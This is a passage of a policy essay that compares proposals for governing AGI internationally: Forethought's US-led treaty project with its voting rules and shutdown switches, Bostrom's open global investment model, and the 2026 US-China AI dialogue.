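Votes would be based on equity, but companies and individuals would have no votes. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, which the United States would hold on its own. Major decisions would include the limits on how the model may behave, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need the consent of at least five of the other eight.

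Without the requirement for the founders' consent, the United States could take every major decision alone in some circumstances. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23 percent, countries would own 77 percent. If only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 percent, which is just over the two-thirds needed. Forethought's summary includes the consent requirement, but the draft treaty in its appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes.

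China would have much less influence. Even if it bought the whole 23 percent and every country in good standing voted with it, together they would have 33 percent of the vote. The founders would have the other 67 percent, just enough to win if they all agreed.

Forethought adds physical checks on the United States. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that using them required the consent of two-thirds. Neutrals might use the same tools in a joint project, but here the United States and its allies would control them.

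The project would try to secure a monopoly. Under the draft treaty, members would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 FLOP, about twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Countries outside the project that accepted the limit would be in good standing and would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

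The project's members would sell AI, decide who may build it and punish those who disobey. Declaring China in breach would be a major decision, so the United States could not do it by a simple majority, but the founders could do it together. Routine decisions might matter even more, because an investigation depends heavily on choices such as which suspicious building to examine first. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries influence over only a few decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day.

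Forethought prefers this to a UN-led project because it seems more feasible, would require fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and would be less vulnerable to Security Council deadlock. It concedes that a UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, and that China's absence could lead to a race or a conflict. Whether accepting these drawbacks is worthwhile depends on the project's purpose. Forethought mainly wants to slow a dangerous race and to stop any one country from controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A coalition without China might achieve some of that, but it could not be a neutral judge between China and the United States.

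The draft treaty would be temporary. Its members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This follows the example of Intelsat, where renegotiation capped the American vote at 40 percent, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). But a country that led in AGI would be giving up far more than one that led in satellites, and might refuse.

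This arrangement would probably have the most compute, the best researchers and the strongest protection against outside spies. It would give American allies some independence from Washington but give China very little, so it does not solve the problem a neutral builder was meant to solve.

### Bostrom's worldwide shareholders

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes relying on property law instead of a treaty. One or more companies would develop AGI under the regulation of their host government, probably that of the United States. People and governments worldwide, including America's rivals, could buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent per country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies, and some of the data centres would be in other countries to make seizure harder.

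Bostrom thinks property rights and company law may be more reliable than a governance scheme invented for AGI. Foreign investors in an AGI company would gain if it succeeded, so their governments would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. He also thinks a UN project would have trouble keeping secrets if it drew its staff from nearly 200 countries.

Owning shares does not necessarily bring much control. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with one, ten and 1,000 votes each, and countries might have to accept rules on responsible AI before buying the more powerful ones. If a company issued only a million one-vote shares and 1,000 of the 1,000-vote shares, each class would have a million votes, so the owners of about 0.1 percent of the shares would have half the votes.

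In the online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that President Trump had left the United States unable to make credible guarantees. Bostrom replied that international investors still wanted American assets, which suggests that they trust American property law more than other American promises. That may be true of ordinary investors, but a rival government has less reason for confidence, because Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022. China's shares would be least secure in a crisis with the United States, which is when China would most need them to be honored.

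Bostrom accepts that rivals would keep their own AI projects under his model, although shareholding might make those projects smaller or less urgent. He also points out that either the company or its host government could refuse to let a dangerous system go ahead. In the American version, China would control neither the company nor the host government.

The model starts from companies that already have chips and engineers, and the host government could help protect each company against spies. But each company would remain subject to its host's laws. The model is also less suited to creating an enforcer, which would have no profits to share. Chinese investments in American AI companies, and American investments in Chinese ones, might still make each government less willing to attack the other's data centres, but neither government could use them to check whether the other was obeying an agreement.

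### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but their announced agenda includes no jointly built enforcer, neutral host or outside inspector. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information the governments would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

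The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents, not technological cooperation or comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. He suggested that technical staff at existing AI safety institutes or new regulators could run the channel. Each government would thus report on itself, with no third party to check for omissions.

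Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a slightly wider agenda on 10 November, when he said he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he has also mentioned future talks on uncontrollable AI agents and on keeping cyber and biological weapons from non-state groups. Shared testing methods could eventually help inspectors, because the two sides would at least agree on how to examine a model.

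The United States and China disagree about who should make the rules. Yeni Şafak reports that China wants the UN to play a central role in governing AI. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In its account of the meeting, the Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

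Bessent said the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The Chinese account said only that AI should remain under human control. If the two governments hold to Bessent's version, they could still accept an enforcement system that detects and reports breaches, but not one that disables a country's weapons on its own authority.
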